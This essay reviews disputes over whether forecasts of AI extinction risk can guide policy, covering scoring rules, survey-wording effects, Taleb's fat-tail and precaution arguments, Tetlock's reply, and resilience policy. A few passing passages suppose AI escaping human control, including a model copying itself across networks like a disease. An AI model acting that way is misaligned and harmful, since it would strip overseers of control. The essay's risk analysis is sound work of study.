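Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters' track records are little help in deciding whom to trust when experts disagree so much about AI extinction, because it is too unlike anything that forecasters have been scored on. They ask readers to imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe the forecaster, because skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting alien landings.

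Narayanan and Kapoor add a statistical argument that would apply even if the subjects were similar. Suppose forecaster A puts the risk at 1%, forecaster B puts it at one in a million, and A has the better record. A may simply be better on everyday questions, which account for most of the score, while overestimating rare events by a factor of thousands. They say that no scoring rule adequately penalizes this mistake. Reciprocal scoring avoids the long wait for an answer, but in their view it doesn't solve this problem or supply a reference class.

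### The thought experiment of F and G

To support the statistical argument, they imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer two different sets of questions. In both sets the true probabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them all. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% even to an event with a one-in-a-million chance.

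F is better by construction. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score, to have a 95% chance that F's record looks better than G's. They conclude that a systematic tendency to overestimate rare events is "empirically undetectable".

A footnote explains how they got these figures. G's minimum forecast, ε, is 0.01. F and G differ only on events less likely than ε, which make up a fraction ε of the questions. On those questions, F's expected lead is roughly ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all the questions, the lead is roughly ε² and ε³. Luck gives each forecaster's score on a single question a variance of about 0.1, so the average over N questions has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N), which must be much smaller than F's lead. This requires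 N to be about 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million, for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, for the Brier score. The footnote leaves out constant factors, and including them gives about 900 million and 5 trillion.

These numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions. Most of the variation in their scores comes from luck in how events turn out, which hides F's tiny lead. If they answer the same questions, the same outcomes determine both scores. On the 99% of questions where the true probability is at least 1%, they give identical forecasts, so their scores don't differ.

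Narayanan and Kapoor do not work out this case. The calculation below is a new one that keeps all their other assumptions. F's average lead per question, over the whole set, is:

Logarithmic score: about ε²/4 = 0.000025

Brier score: ε³/3 = 0.00000033

The difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of about ε/2 = 0.005 under the logarithmic rule and ε²/√3 = 0.000058 under the Brier rule. For F to come out ahead with 95% probability, the average lead must be 1.645 standard deviations above zero. The number of questions needed is therefore:

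N = (1.645 × standard deviation ÷ average lead)²

| Scoring rule | Different questions (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Same questions | Of which with a true probability below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 100 million | 108,000 | 1,080 |
| Brier | 1 trillion | 81,000 | 810 |

About 100,000 shared questions are enough to compare F with G under either rule. Only the 1,000 or so questions about rare events help distinguish them, so an organiser could drop the other 99,000. About five of the thousand rare events would happen, so the result would be approximate, but the comparison would need far fewer than a trillion questions.

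Even a thousand questions is a lot, and the reason is that G is nearly as good as F. When the true probability is below 1%, it averages 0.5% in this example, so G is typically wrong by a factor of two. The dispute about AI involves much larger differences. Take forecaster A, who says 1%, and forecaster B, who says one in a million, and suppose that each gives that same number for 300 independent events. If none of the events happens, the probability of that result is:

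If A is right: 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

If B is right: 0.999999³⁰⁰ = 0.9997

The result is about 20 times more likely if B is right. If exactly one of the 300 events happens, the evidence favours A by about 500 to 1. The logarithmic score reflects this evidence in full, since the difference between two forecasters' total scores is the logarithm of this ratio. For the XPT's medians for AI extinction, 3% and 0.38%, about 110 questions without an event would favour the lower number by 20 to 1.

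Scoring rules can detect overestimation of rare events given a few hundred suitable questions, but there are not hundreds of comparable, independent questions about extinction. Questions about extinction by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100 all concern the same event. Three hundred questions about AI disasters in different countries would not be independent if a single flawed model could cause all of the disasters. Nobody could score the forecasts if humanity did go extinct.

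Organisers could test forecasters on rare events that people survive, such as unusual accidents or sudden political collapses. They would learn who forecasts such events well, but would still have to decide whether that skill carries over to AI, which is the reference-class problem again. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strong on that point, and the calculation about F and G adds little to it.

### How wording changes small probabilities

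A more immediate problem is that people's answers about rare events can depend on how the question is asked. Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The researchers then questioned the same sample using a different method. They gave eight or ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked people to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction from all causes fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

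Most people presumably learned nothing about AI between the two surveys. titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind, and points out that it could work in both directions. People mostly use percentages for things with a reasonable chance of happening, so asking for a percentage may push answers above 1%. They associate odds with rare events like winning the lottery or being struck by lightning, so asking for odds may push answers down.

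The second survey changed both the format and the examples, so it cannot show which mattered more. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about this. One expected odds to lower the answers even with very few examples. Another thought the very unlikely examples mattered more, and suggested testing this by showing one group percentages, with examples as unlikely as a newborn becoming US president, and another group odds, with no example rarer than 1 in 100.

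Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a follow-up that suggests the examples influenced people's answers. When the researchers removed the least likely examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may not have known what such numbers mean, or they may have meant that the risk was as low as the list allowed. In either case, neither 1 in 15 million nor 5% is the public's real estimate.

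Odds can also mislead. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people can misread "1 in 700" as a bigger risk than "1 in 500" because 700 is the bigger number. It suggests that below 1%, expected frequencies with a fixed denominator, such as 3 in every 10,000, may be clearer than percentages with decimals. It also recommends giving the same figure in more than one format. A tournament could easily do this by showing forecasters who type 0.4% the equivalent "4 in 1,000" and asking whether they meant it.

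The effect of wording on superforecasters and experts is less clear. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected it to be smaller than the effect on the public, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that the public's estimates had fallen so far that even a much smaller effect could reduce the superforecasters' figure a thousandfold. By September 2024 the Institute had not repeated the experiment with either group.

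The XPT contains one piece of indirect evidence. Superforecasters' median probability of AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so having to answer in percentages did not stop them from giving a tiny number. They might still have given a different one if asked for odds.

People with professional knowledge of AI can still give inconsistent forecasts. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a 2023 survey of AI experts. The median date by which they expected AI to match humans at all tasks was 2047, but for the full automation of human labour it was 2116. The two questions differ in substance as well as wording, but that does not obviously justify a 69-year gap. Policymakers can also attach unusual meanings to probabilities. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist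 about AI and put the chance that it causes human extinction at about 15%, forty times the superforecasters' median.

### Measuring skill at small probabilities

Karger takes the survey results as a reason for more research. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the Institute listed better ways of eliciting low probabilities as one of its priorities. In 2024 Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on the subject. Early data suggested that some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others, but Karger cautioned that the team had forecasts from only a few hundred people and did not yet know what worked.

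This kind of experiment avoids much of the statistical difficulty in the F and G example. Researchers don't have to wait for rare events if they already know how often they happen. They can ask people for the chance that an American will die of a bee or wasp sting and compare the answers with the mortality data. One question is enough to show that someone who says 1% is wrong.

Karger tried this on Rodriguez during the interview. Rodriguez first guessed that the chance was below one in a million, then changed the answer to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning, 1 in 300,000. Karger said the right answer was about 1 in 50,000. The comparison therefore raised Rodriguez's estimate and made it more accurate. In the public survey, comparisons lowered estimates, and nobody knows whether that made them more accurate. Karger stressed that one success does not show that comparisons help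 on average.

Extinction from AI has no base rate, which makes it harder to forecast than deaths from lightning. Karger hopes to approach the harder problem in stages, for instance by asking for the chance that lightning will kill a random person fifty years from now. The base rate still helps with that question, but forecasters must also allow for changes in technology. Such experiments could identify people who use small probabilities competently and methods that help them do it, but could not show that those people understand AI.

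### Whether the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor go beyond saying that the estimates are unreliable. They also suspect that most of them are too high, for several reasons.

One source of shared bias is selection. People often go into AI research because they believe the technology will change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. In the AI safety community, a high "p(doom)", or estimated probability that AI will lead to disaster, can be a sign of commitment to the cause. Forecasting also overlaps with effective altruism, so people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take it up. In most fields, events would soon correct a shared bias. If election forecasters always favoured incumbents, a few elections would expose the error, but forecasts of AI extinction can't be corrected this way.

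Research on other subjects gives some support to the idea that people overestimate rare events. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* describes a 1978 study in which people consistently overestimated the rarest causes of death. It also cites a survey in which teenagers put their chance of dying in the near future at 18.6%, when the actual figure was 0.04%. People could make this error without any special fear of death, because when the true probability is close to zero, a careless or poorly informed estimate has far more room to be too high than too low. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* calls this an end-of-scale effect and notes that it pulls estimates towards 50%.

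titotal describes a related habit as "humility bias". Asked about a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years, an imaginary friend called Ed says that he knows little about volcanoes, so it would be overconfident to rule one out, and settles on 5%. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%. Ed has treated ignorance about an event as a reason to think it fairly likely.

Similar evidence comes from people with money at stake. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025) studied Kalshi, an American prediction market where a contract's price can be read as a probability. Low-priced contracts won too rarely for buyers to break even. Market prices reflect traders' taste for long shots as well as their beliefs, but the study shows that researchers can find an upward bias at the low end of the scale when there are enough questions.

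The XPT superforecasters do not fit this account very well. They were far less likely than the experts to have attended effective altruism meetups, so if selection into a worried community explains high estimates, it explains the experts' 3% much better than the superforecasters' 0.38%. The superforecasters also put the risk of extinction by 2030 at one in a million, an estimate Ed would never have given. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more weight on the superforecasters' numbers than on the experts', but think even these could be vast overestimates. That is possible, though the XPT gives no particular reason to believe it.

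Another result from the tournament seems to help their case. Participants had to predict what others would say, and those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, against 7% for those in the bottom fifth. The equivalent figures for experts were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the best predictors best understood their opponents' arguments. But participants may simply have assumed that others agreed with them. Because most gave low numbers, that assumption would have led to good predictions from people with low estimates and bad ones from people with very high estimates.

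Narayanan and Kapoor also blame the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty for a wrong forecast of 0%. They argue that an unsure forecaster should therefore choose a number from the high end of the plausible range. This does not explain the XPT's figures. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants were not paid for accuracy when they gave their own beliefs about extinction, and that the report mainly used those answers. The prizes were for separate predictions of what other people would say.

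The argument's account of bias is also doubtful. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the world is fairly safe, with an extinction risk of one in a million, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous, with a risk of 4%. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.04, or about 0.4%. A proper scoring rule rewards the forecaster for reporting that figure. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that the rule rewards the mean, but suggest that the median, here one in a million, might better express what people consider a true belief. But for someone deciding how much to spend on prevention, 0.4% is the relevant number because it includes the possibility that the world is dangerous.

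The same reasoning gives grounds to distrust extremely low estimates. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* that an expert's calculation of the probability of a disaster holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the calculated figure. The paper's test case was safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Anyone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in 30 million has to be extraordinarily sure of the reasons for thinking it won't happen.

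Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters should allow for errors in their own models, but argue that doing so makes the final number a guess, because no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong. That is true, but leaving out the allowance means guessing that the model cannot be wrong, which is less plausible.

Forecasters can underestimate unfamiliar events too. In 2015 the election analyst Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He split the campaign into stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each one. titotal thinks the most likely mistake was ignoring that the stages were related, since a candidate strong enough to survive one is more likely to survive the next. Someone who breaks extinction from AI into a long series of steps can make the same mistake.

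Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they find them less persuasive and think the burden of proof falls on people who want governments to restrict AI. That may be a sensible rule for political debate, but we cannot use it to judge whether 0.38% is too high. Someone who looks only for reasons the estimates are too high will naturally conclude that they are.

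### Defences of probabilities for unique events

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Scott Alexander that it is fine in principle to give a probability to a one-off event. They describe their objection as an empirical one about AI and policy.

Molly Hickman, a co-author of the XPT paper who had since moved to the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. A number can be a guess, but its meaning is clearer than a word's. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves discuss policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible", and readers will not agree on what that means. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* cites evidence that when people translated the word "possible" into a number, the middle half of their answers could span 43 percentage points.

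Numbers also make it easier to see how beliefs should change. In Hickman's example, one person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another at 10%. Both would worry more if AI enabled a cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day, but the first thinks such an attack has a 1% chance of happening, while the second thinks it has an 80% chance. Hickman has the first person raise their estimate to one in a thousand after the attack. Under the rules of probability, it can rise to at most one in 10,000, because the new estimate multiplied by the 1% chance of an attack cannot exceed the original one in a million. Nobody could have spotted this small error if both people had just said "unlikely".

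Hickman disagreed that a lack of precedents makes forecasting pointless. James Acton, who wrote about nuclear escalation for Metaculus, compared forecasting it to predicting a modern US presidential election using only results from before 1804. Acton still thought it was worth trying, partly because it makes people ask what would raise or lower the risk.

Hickman was also not troubled that a repeat of the XPT might give different numbers, because forecasts should change with the news. Metaculus, for example, put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February. The invasion began on 24 February. Over the same weeks, some press articles said that an invasion was a distinct possibility and others said that it would not happen.

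This is good evidence that forecasting works in geopolitics, which Narayanan and Kapoor already accept, but it doesn't answer the objection about AI. Forecasters got new evidence from troop movements every week, wars have happened before, and the question resolved within months. A change in the estimated risk from AI would be informative if new evidence caused it, but the public survey shows that a new question format can change the estimate far more.

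*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends rough probabilities by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch, also without large statistical trials to rely on. The paper argues that when a decision is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with imprecise and disputed expert judgments. But the shuttle had flown before, and its engineers understood the physics of the parts that worried them. AI forecasters have less experience and less understanding to draw on, so the comparison supports using rough estimates more than it supports trusting any particular one.

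The two sides are closest on shorter-term questions about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, and that someone who has predicted past milestones well will probably do well on future ones. They worry mainly that the milestones are poor measures of what matters. For example, a Metaculus question gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but it defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Hickman thinks that if somebody is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves, that is a reason to discount their assurances that AI is all hype. This seems right, but a forecaster could predict every benchmark correctly and still be wrong about whether people will keep control of the systems.

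One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked what a probability of AI extinction assumes about people's efforts to prevent it. With an asteroid, scientists can estimate the risk if nobody intervenes and then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because companies already work on making their systems controllable in order to build products people want to buy. A forecast of 1% could mean that the danger is small, or that it is large but people will probably deal with it, and these would call for different policies. Tournaments can reduce the ambiguity by asking for forecasts under specific policies, but the XPT's headline figures are not conditional on specific policies.

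The other reader, Hickman, asked whether the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, and by how much they expected the risk to rise. Their claim compares two probabilities of an event they consider too uncertain to forecast.

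## The view that policy should rest on precaution or resilience instead of a probability

Governments that set aside probabilities of AI catastrophe still need an AI policy. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, thinks societies should take precautions against threats that could ruin them, even if nobody can say how likely those threats are. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Defenders of forecasting tournaments reply that choosing precautions or deciding where to build resilience requires some idea of what is likely.

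### Why the chance of a disaster is a poor guide to its cost

Taleb (2020), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, recalls a trader who angered his boss by saying the market would probably go up when he had bet on a fall. The bet was consistent with his forecast because he thought a fall would be much bigger than a rise, so betting on it had the better expected return.

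Tournament questions usually ask whether something will pass a threshold, such as a million deaths in an epidemic. Call the threshold K, and let P(x) be the chance that the harm exceeds x. Then:

Expected harm from events above K = K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K upward

The first term counts every event above the threshold as if it had only just reached it, and the integral adds the harm beyond the threshold. If an epidemic has a 2% chance of killing more than a million people, the first term is 20,000 expected deaths. The 2% forecast gives no information about the integral.

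When harm follows a bell curve, the second term is small. For a threshold that events pass one time in 10,000, Taleb calculates that the full figure is only about 6% higher than the first term. But wars, pandemics and financial losses are fat-tailed, meaning that rare extreme values account for much of the total. The usual model for them is the Pareto distribution, in which P(x) = P(K) × (K/x)^a for any x above K. The number a is the tail index, and the lower it is, the more slowly events become rarer as they get bigger. For a above 1, the integral comes to K × P(K)/(a − 1), so:

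Expected harm from events above K = K × P(K) × a/(a − 1)

The total is 1.5 times the first term with a tail index of 3, and 11 times with an index of 1.1, or 220,000 deaths in the epidemic example. With an index of 1 or below, the integral grows without limit, so the expected harm is infinite.

In 2007 the bank Morgan Stanley tried to protect itself against a collapse in the American property market. According to Taleb, it arranged its trades to profit from a mild decline, without realising that it would lose heavily in a severe one. It correctly predicted a fall, but the word "collapse" covers falls of many sizes.

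Taleb suspects that a similar confusion explains some of the evidence that people overestimate rare events. When researchers ask about deaths from tornadoes or botulism, people may be considering how bad such events can get as well as how often they happen. The researchers then count their answers as errors about probability.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo applied the argument to COVID-19 in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020). Earlier work by Cirillo and Taleb on 72 historical pandemics had put the tail index for deaths below 1, which means that the average of past death tolls never settles on a stable value, however many pandemics are counted. The three authors called the use of superforecasters for such risks a "masquerade". They recommended extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that uses the largest past events to estimate the shape of the tail, and pointed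 out that the Dutch build their dykes for extreme sea levels, not average ones.

### How much of this applies to AI

For extinction, the probability is the number a policymaker needs, because the size of the event is fixed. The XPT defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving, so the number of deaths could vary by less than one part in a million. Taleb's own formula reduces to probability times harm when the harm is the same for every event above the threshold. People disagree about how bad extinction would be, since some count all the generations that would never be born, but they all multiply the value they choose by the probability.

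The XPT's threshold for a catastrophe was the death of 10% of humanity. No event can kill more than ten times that many people, so the expected deaths from such catastrophes cannot exceed ten times K × P(K), where K is the number of deaths at the threshold and P(K) is the probability of reaching it. Taleb notes that analysts can usually treat the number of victims as unlimited because the ceiling is so remote, but here the ceiling is close to the threshold.

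The table gives the ratio of the full expected harm to K × P(K) for several tail indices. In the last two columns, the integral stops at a world population of 8 billion.

| Tail index | No ceiling | Threshold of 10% of humanity | Threshold of 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| 1 | Infinite | 3.3 | 12.3 |
| 0.5 | Infinite | 5.3 | 565 |

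XPT forecasters estimated the chances of both catastrophe and extinction, which gives some information about the tail. The superforecasters' medians for 2100 were a 2.13% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity and a 0.38% chance that it kills nearly everyone. If the remaining 1.75% consists of events that kill exactly a tenth, the expected toll is 0.56% of humanity. If those events kill almost everyone, it is 2.13%. The same calculation with the AI experts' medians gives a range of 3.9% to 12%.

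Combining medians like this is crude. K × P(K) alone would give 0.21% for the superforecasters and 1.2% for the experts, so Taleb is right that the simple figure is too low, by a factor of at least two and a half. But the two groups' ranges don't overlap, so for these two questions, which group is right matters more than the shape of the tail.

His argument is much stronger for lower thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's study of biological risk asked about epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, and the worst of those could kill tens of thousands of times as many people. The experts' estimate of 1.5% a year is therefore a poor guide to how many people would die. Their estimate that AI could raise the annual risk fivefold is still useful, as long as AI would make such epidemics more frequent but not larger.

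### Precaution against ruin

Taleb also thinks some harms differ in kind from others because nobody recovers from them. Someone who plays Russian roulette for money can't average the winnings over many games, since a single loss ends the series. Societies face the same problem if they keep taking small risks of ruin. If each new technology carried a 1% risk of ruin, a society would have a 37% chance of surviving a hundred of them and less than a 1% chance of surviving five hundred.

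In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) therefore put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky action. They argued that if people suspect an action could severely damage public health or the environment worldwide, nobody should take it until scientists are nearly certain it is safe. Under this rule, poor evidence is a reason for more caution. For example, they wrote that airline passengers who are unsure about the pilot's skill should get off while they still can.

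They accepted that some claims of risk are frivolous. They limited the rule to fat-tailed risks that threaten a whole system and are multiplicative, meaning that each case causes more cases. The rule therefore covers COVID-19, which is contagious, but not car accidents. The 2014 paper applied the rule to genetically modified crops but treated nuclear energy differently because its possible harm was more limited and better understood.

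It is hard to say whether AI belongs in this class. A model that copied itself across computer networks could spread like a disease, whereas a faulty program for sorting job applications would do limited damage in each firm that used it. Anyone who applies the precautionary principle to AI has to judge whether a self-copying model is a serious prospect. Extreme value theory can't help with that because it relies on data from past disasters, and AI has not yet caused any of the relevant kind.

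The principle also forbids any action with a suspected risk of ruin, so it can't be used to choose between two options that both carry one. For example, some people fear that companies will lose control of powerful AI if governments let development continue. Others fear that strict controls would leave powerful AI in the hands of one government or company that nobody could then remove.

### Tetlock's reply

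Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that superforecasting was meant to improve forecasts on near-term geopolitical questions and was never meant to estimate the tails of distributions. Dismissing it because it doesn't measure the risk of a world war, they wrote, is like dismissing a 30% improvement in human eyesight because people still can't see predators miles away. Better short-term forecasts could also provide early warnings. A small naval clash in the South China Sea, for example, matters partly because it could lead to war between China and the United States.

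They used signal detection theory, which distinguishes between a person's skill at telling real threats from harmless cases and the choice of when to sound the alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold catches more real threats but also causes more false alarms. The figures below come from hypothetical curves, roughly based on results from the IARPA tournament. A false-alarm rate of 16% means that 16% of harmless cases set off the alarm.

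| Real threats caught | False alarms, superforecasters | False alarms, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers concluded that their research programme and Taleb's complement each other. They try to improve the trade-off between missed threats and false alarms, while Taleb wants governments to accept many more false alarms when the threat is to a whole system. But the table also supports Taleb's view, because better forecasters are little help to someone who insists on catching 99% of real threats. To catch that many, even the superforecasters raise the alarm in 90% of harmless cases.

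The burden of false alarms also depends on what share of suspected threats are real. If half are real, superforecasters who catch 50% of them raise about one false alarm for every three threats they catch. If only one in a thousand is real, they raise about 320 false alarms for each threat they catch, and ordinary forecasters raise about 620. A government deciding how many alarms it can act on therefore still needs to estimate the probability that a suspected threat is real.

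The main point of the reply was that Taleb, who accepts that some risk claims are frivolous, needs a tacit judgment of probability to pick them out. Without one, anyone who can tell a frightening enough story gets a veto over new technology, and people have told such stories about genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers asked how improbable a story must be before even an extreme value theorist would ignore it, and pointed out that the mathematics of fat tails doesn't provide the answer.

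A simple calculation shows why they have a point. If a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L, it is worth taking when the chance of the loss is greater than C/L. For a loss a thousand times the cost, the threshold is 0.1%. Someone who fears ruin can argue for a very large L, and so a very low threshold, but the threshold falls to zero only if L is infinite. Then any story that might be true would justify any expense, which Taleb does not want either.

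Tetlock and his co-authors admitted that there are sound statistical reasons to expect superforecasting methods to improve forecasts less and less as events become rarer, and that the benefit may fall to zero. Nobody had tested how rare events have to be for that to happen. They hoped that better measures of accuracy for rare events would help, and suggested asking forecasters for whole distributions of outcomes when a question concerns the tail. If the benefit does vanish, Tetlock's criticism of Taleb still holds, because decisions about precaution would still rely on probabilities, but tournaments would be unable to improve those probabilities.

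### Taleb's rejoinder

In *The Probability Conflation* (2023), Taleb, Richman and colleagues disagreed that the programmes complement each other. They wrote that for fat-tailed quantities, the probability of passing a threshold "cannot be a practical proxy" for the expected harm beyond it. If a distribution becomes more skewed, the probability can fall while the expected harm rises, because fewer events pass the threshold but those that do are much larger.

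They also published a new result on how an error in a probability affects the estimated size of an event. If a government wants to know what size of war has a 1% chance of happening, and war sizes follow a Pareto distribution, the answer is proportional to P^(−1/a), where P is the probability and a is the tail index. With a tail index of 0.5, an analyst who uses 1% when the correct probability is 0.5% gets a quarter of the correct size. Under some conditions, the expected error in the size is infinite even though the error in the probability is small. This is a serious problem for anyone planning hospital capacity for a pandemic. It does not affect forecasts of extinction, where the size is known and only the probability is in doubt.

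Their claim that skill at predicting the probability provides "no information" on expected harm is too strong. In their own Pareto formula, expected harm is proportional to P(K) for a fixed tail index, so doubling the probability doubles the expected harm. A forecast is misleading when people use it without considering the tail, but they need both to estimate expected harm.

Taleb and colleagues also rejected the language of false positives. They think it suits medical tests but not insurance. Homeowners whose houses never burn down don't regard their policies as false alarms, but insurers still use the frequency of fires to set premiums, and homeowners can't insure against everything. Tetlock had made a similar point about governments, which can't fully prepare for every threat and must set priorities.

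Tetlock, Lu and Mellers challenged Taleb to publish the results of his investment strategies, which are designed to profit from extreme events. Taleb and colleagues called it unscientific to test a mathematical claim with one trading record. They then applied much the same test to the superforecasters by asking why those forecasters weren't rich if their forecasts were so useful.

A more useful disagreement was about how much a better probability would change decisions. Taleb and colleagues asked whether anyone would act differently if the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea went from 15% to 17%. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers had asked what a prudent president would have done in autumn 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. The dispute over AI extinction is closer in size to the pandemic example, since the estimates of the XPT's AI experts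 and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight, but it lacks the kind of warning signs that could have changed the president's mind.

### Policies that don't depend on the estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor share much of Taleb's distrust of probabilities and his dislike of cost-benefit analysis for extreme risks. But while Taleb would make the people who propose a dangerous activity show that it is safe, Narayanan and Kapoor would put the burden of proof on those who propose restrictions, who would have to show that the danger justifies them.

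*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* warns in particular against governments multiplying an uncertain probability by an enormous loss. It compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice. By that reasoning, if extinction is infinitely bad, preventing it should always be everyone's top priority. Even if the loss is finite, a 1% risk to billions of lives could seem to justify stopping AI development, but the paper argues that it would be unwise to do that based on a guess.

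Their other argument, about legitimacy, is that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think a government that banned open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and modify, would owe the companies, researchers and users it restricted a better explanation than the median answer from a tournament. They recommend policies that are reasonable across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that such policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

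Narayanan and Kapoor developed this view into a programme in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Its main premise is that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it. They do not expect this premise to persuade everyone who worries about superintelligence, so they want governments to prefer policies that people with different values can accept and that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

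They sorted resilience policies into four groups and described the first three as "no regret" policies:

- protecting institutions that AI could weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, for example by funding research on AI risks and hiring technical experts in government
- measures that help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reporting of accidents
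- promoting competition and wide access to AI, including through open models

They acknowledged that the fourth group would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They wrote that governments should still pursue it, but cautiously, and be ready to change course.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan explained how resilience had worked against earlier threats. When worms began spreading across the internet, companies paid people to report security flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and got better at distributing fixes. Governments did not restrict access to computers. The process was painful, and for a time teenagers could take down major websites. In biology, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous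 materials, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan thought governments had neglected resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas the executive can restrict a few AI companies on its own. Since then the idea has attracted serious money. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", as Woollaston (2026) reported in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*

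Researchers who study national security and infrastructure have made related proposals. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argued that a country's gains from AI depend on what remains after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, so resilience is part of competing well. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warned that American infrastructure operators were adopting AI faster than they could protect against its risks. Neither argument needs a probability of extinction, since power companies, for example, can see that they are becoming dependent on AI and already know how much damage a blackout does.

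Another, deeper reason to prefer resilience is that forecasters in a tournament can't give a probability to an outcome that nobody has thought of. Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, argued that governments deciding whether to use AI in public services may not know all the possible consequences, or even all their options. A well-run hospital system with spare capacity may help even if nobody foresaw the outcome.

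### The forecasts behind resilience

Funders of resilience still have to divide their money among risks, and the right division depends partly on how likely each risk is. A foundation with $25 billion, for example, must decide how much to spend on pandemics, cyberattacks and unemployment. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, 2025) proposes using a set of indicators to assess a country's vulnerability and resilience to risks from advanced AI. Such an assessment could show a government where it is weakest, but the government would still need to know which weaknesses an AI-related shock is likely to expose.

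The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) wants governments to keep their options open across a broad range of scenarios. The first assumption in its argument is that there is "a real possibility" of transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did) within ten years. This is a probability judgment without a number, and someone who put the probability at one in a million would have little reason to accept the argument.

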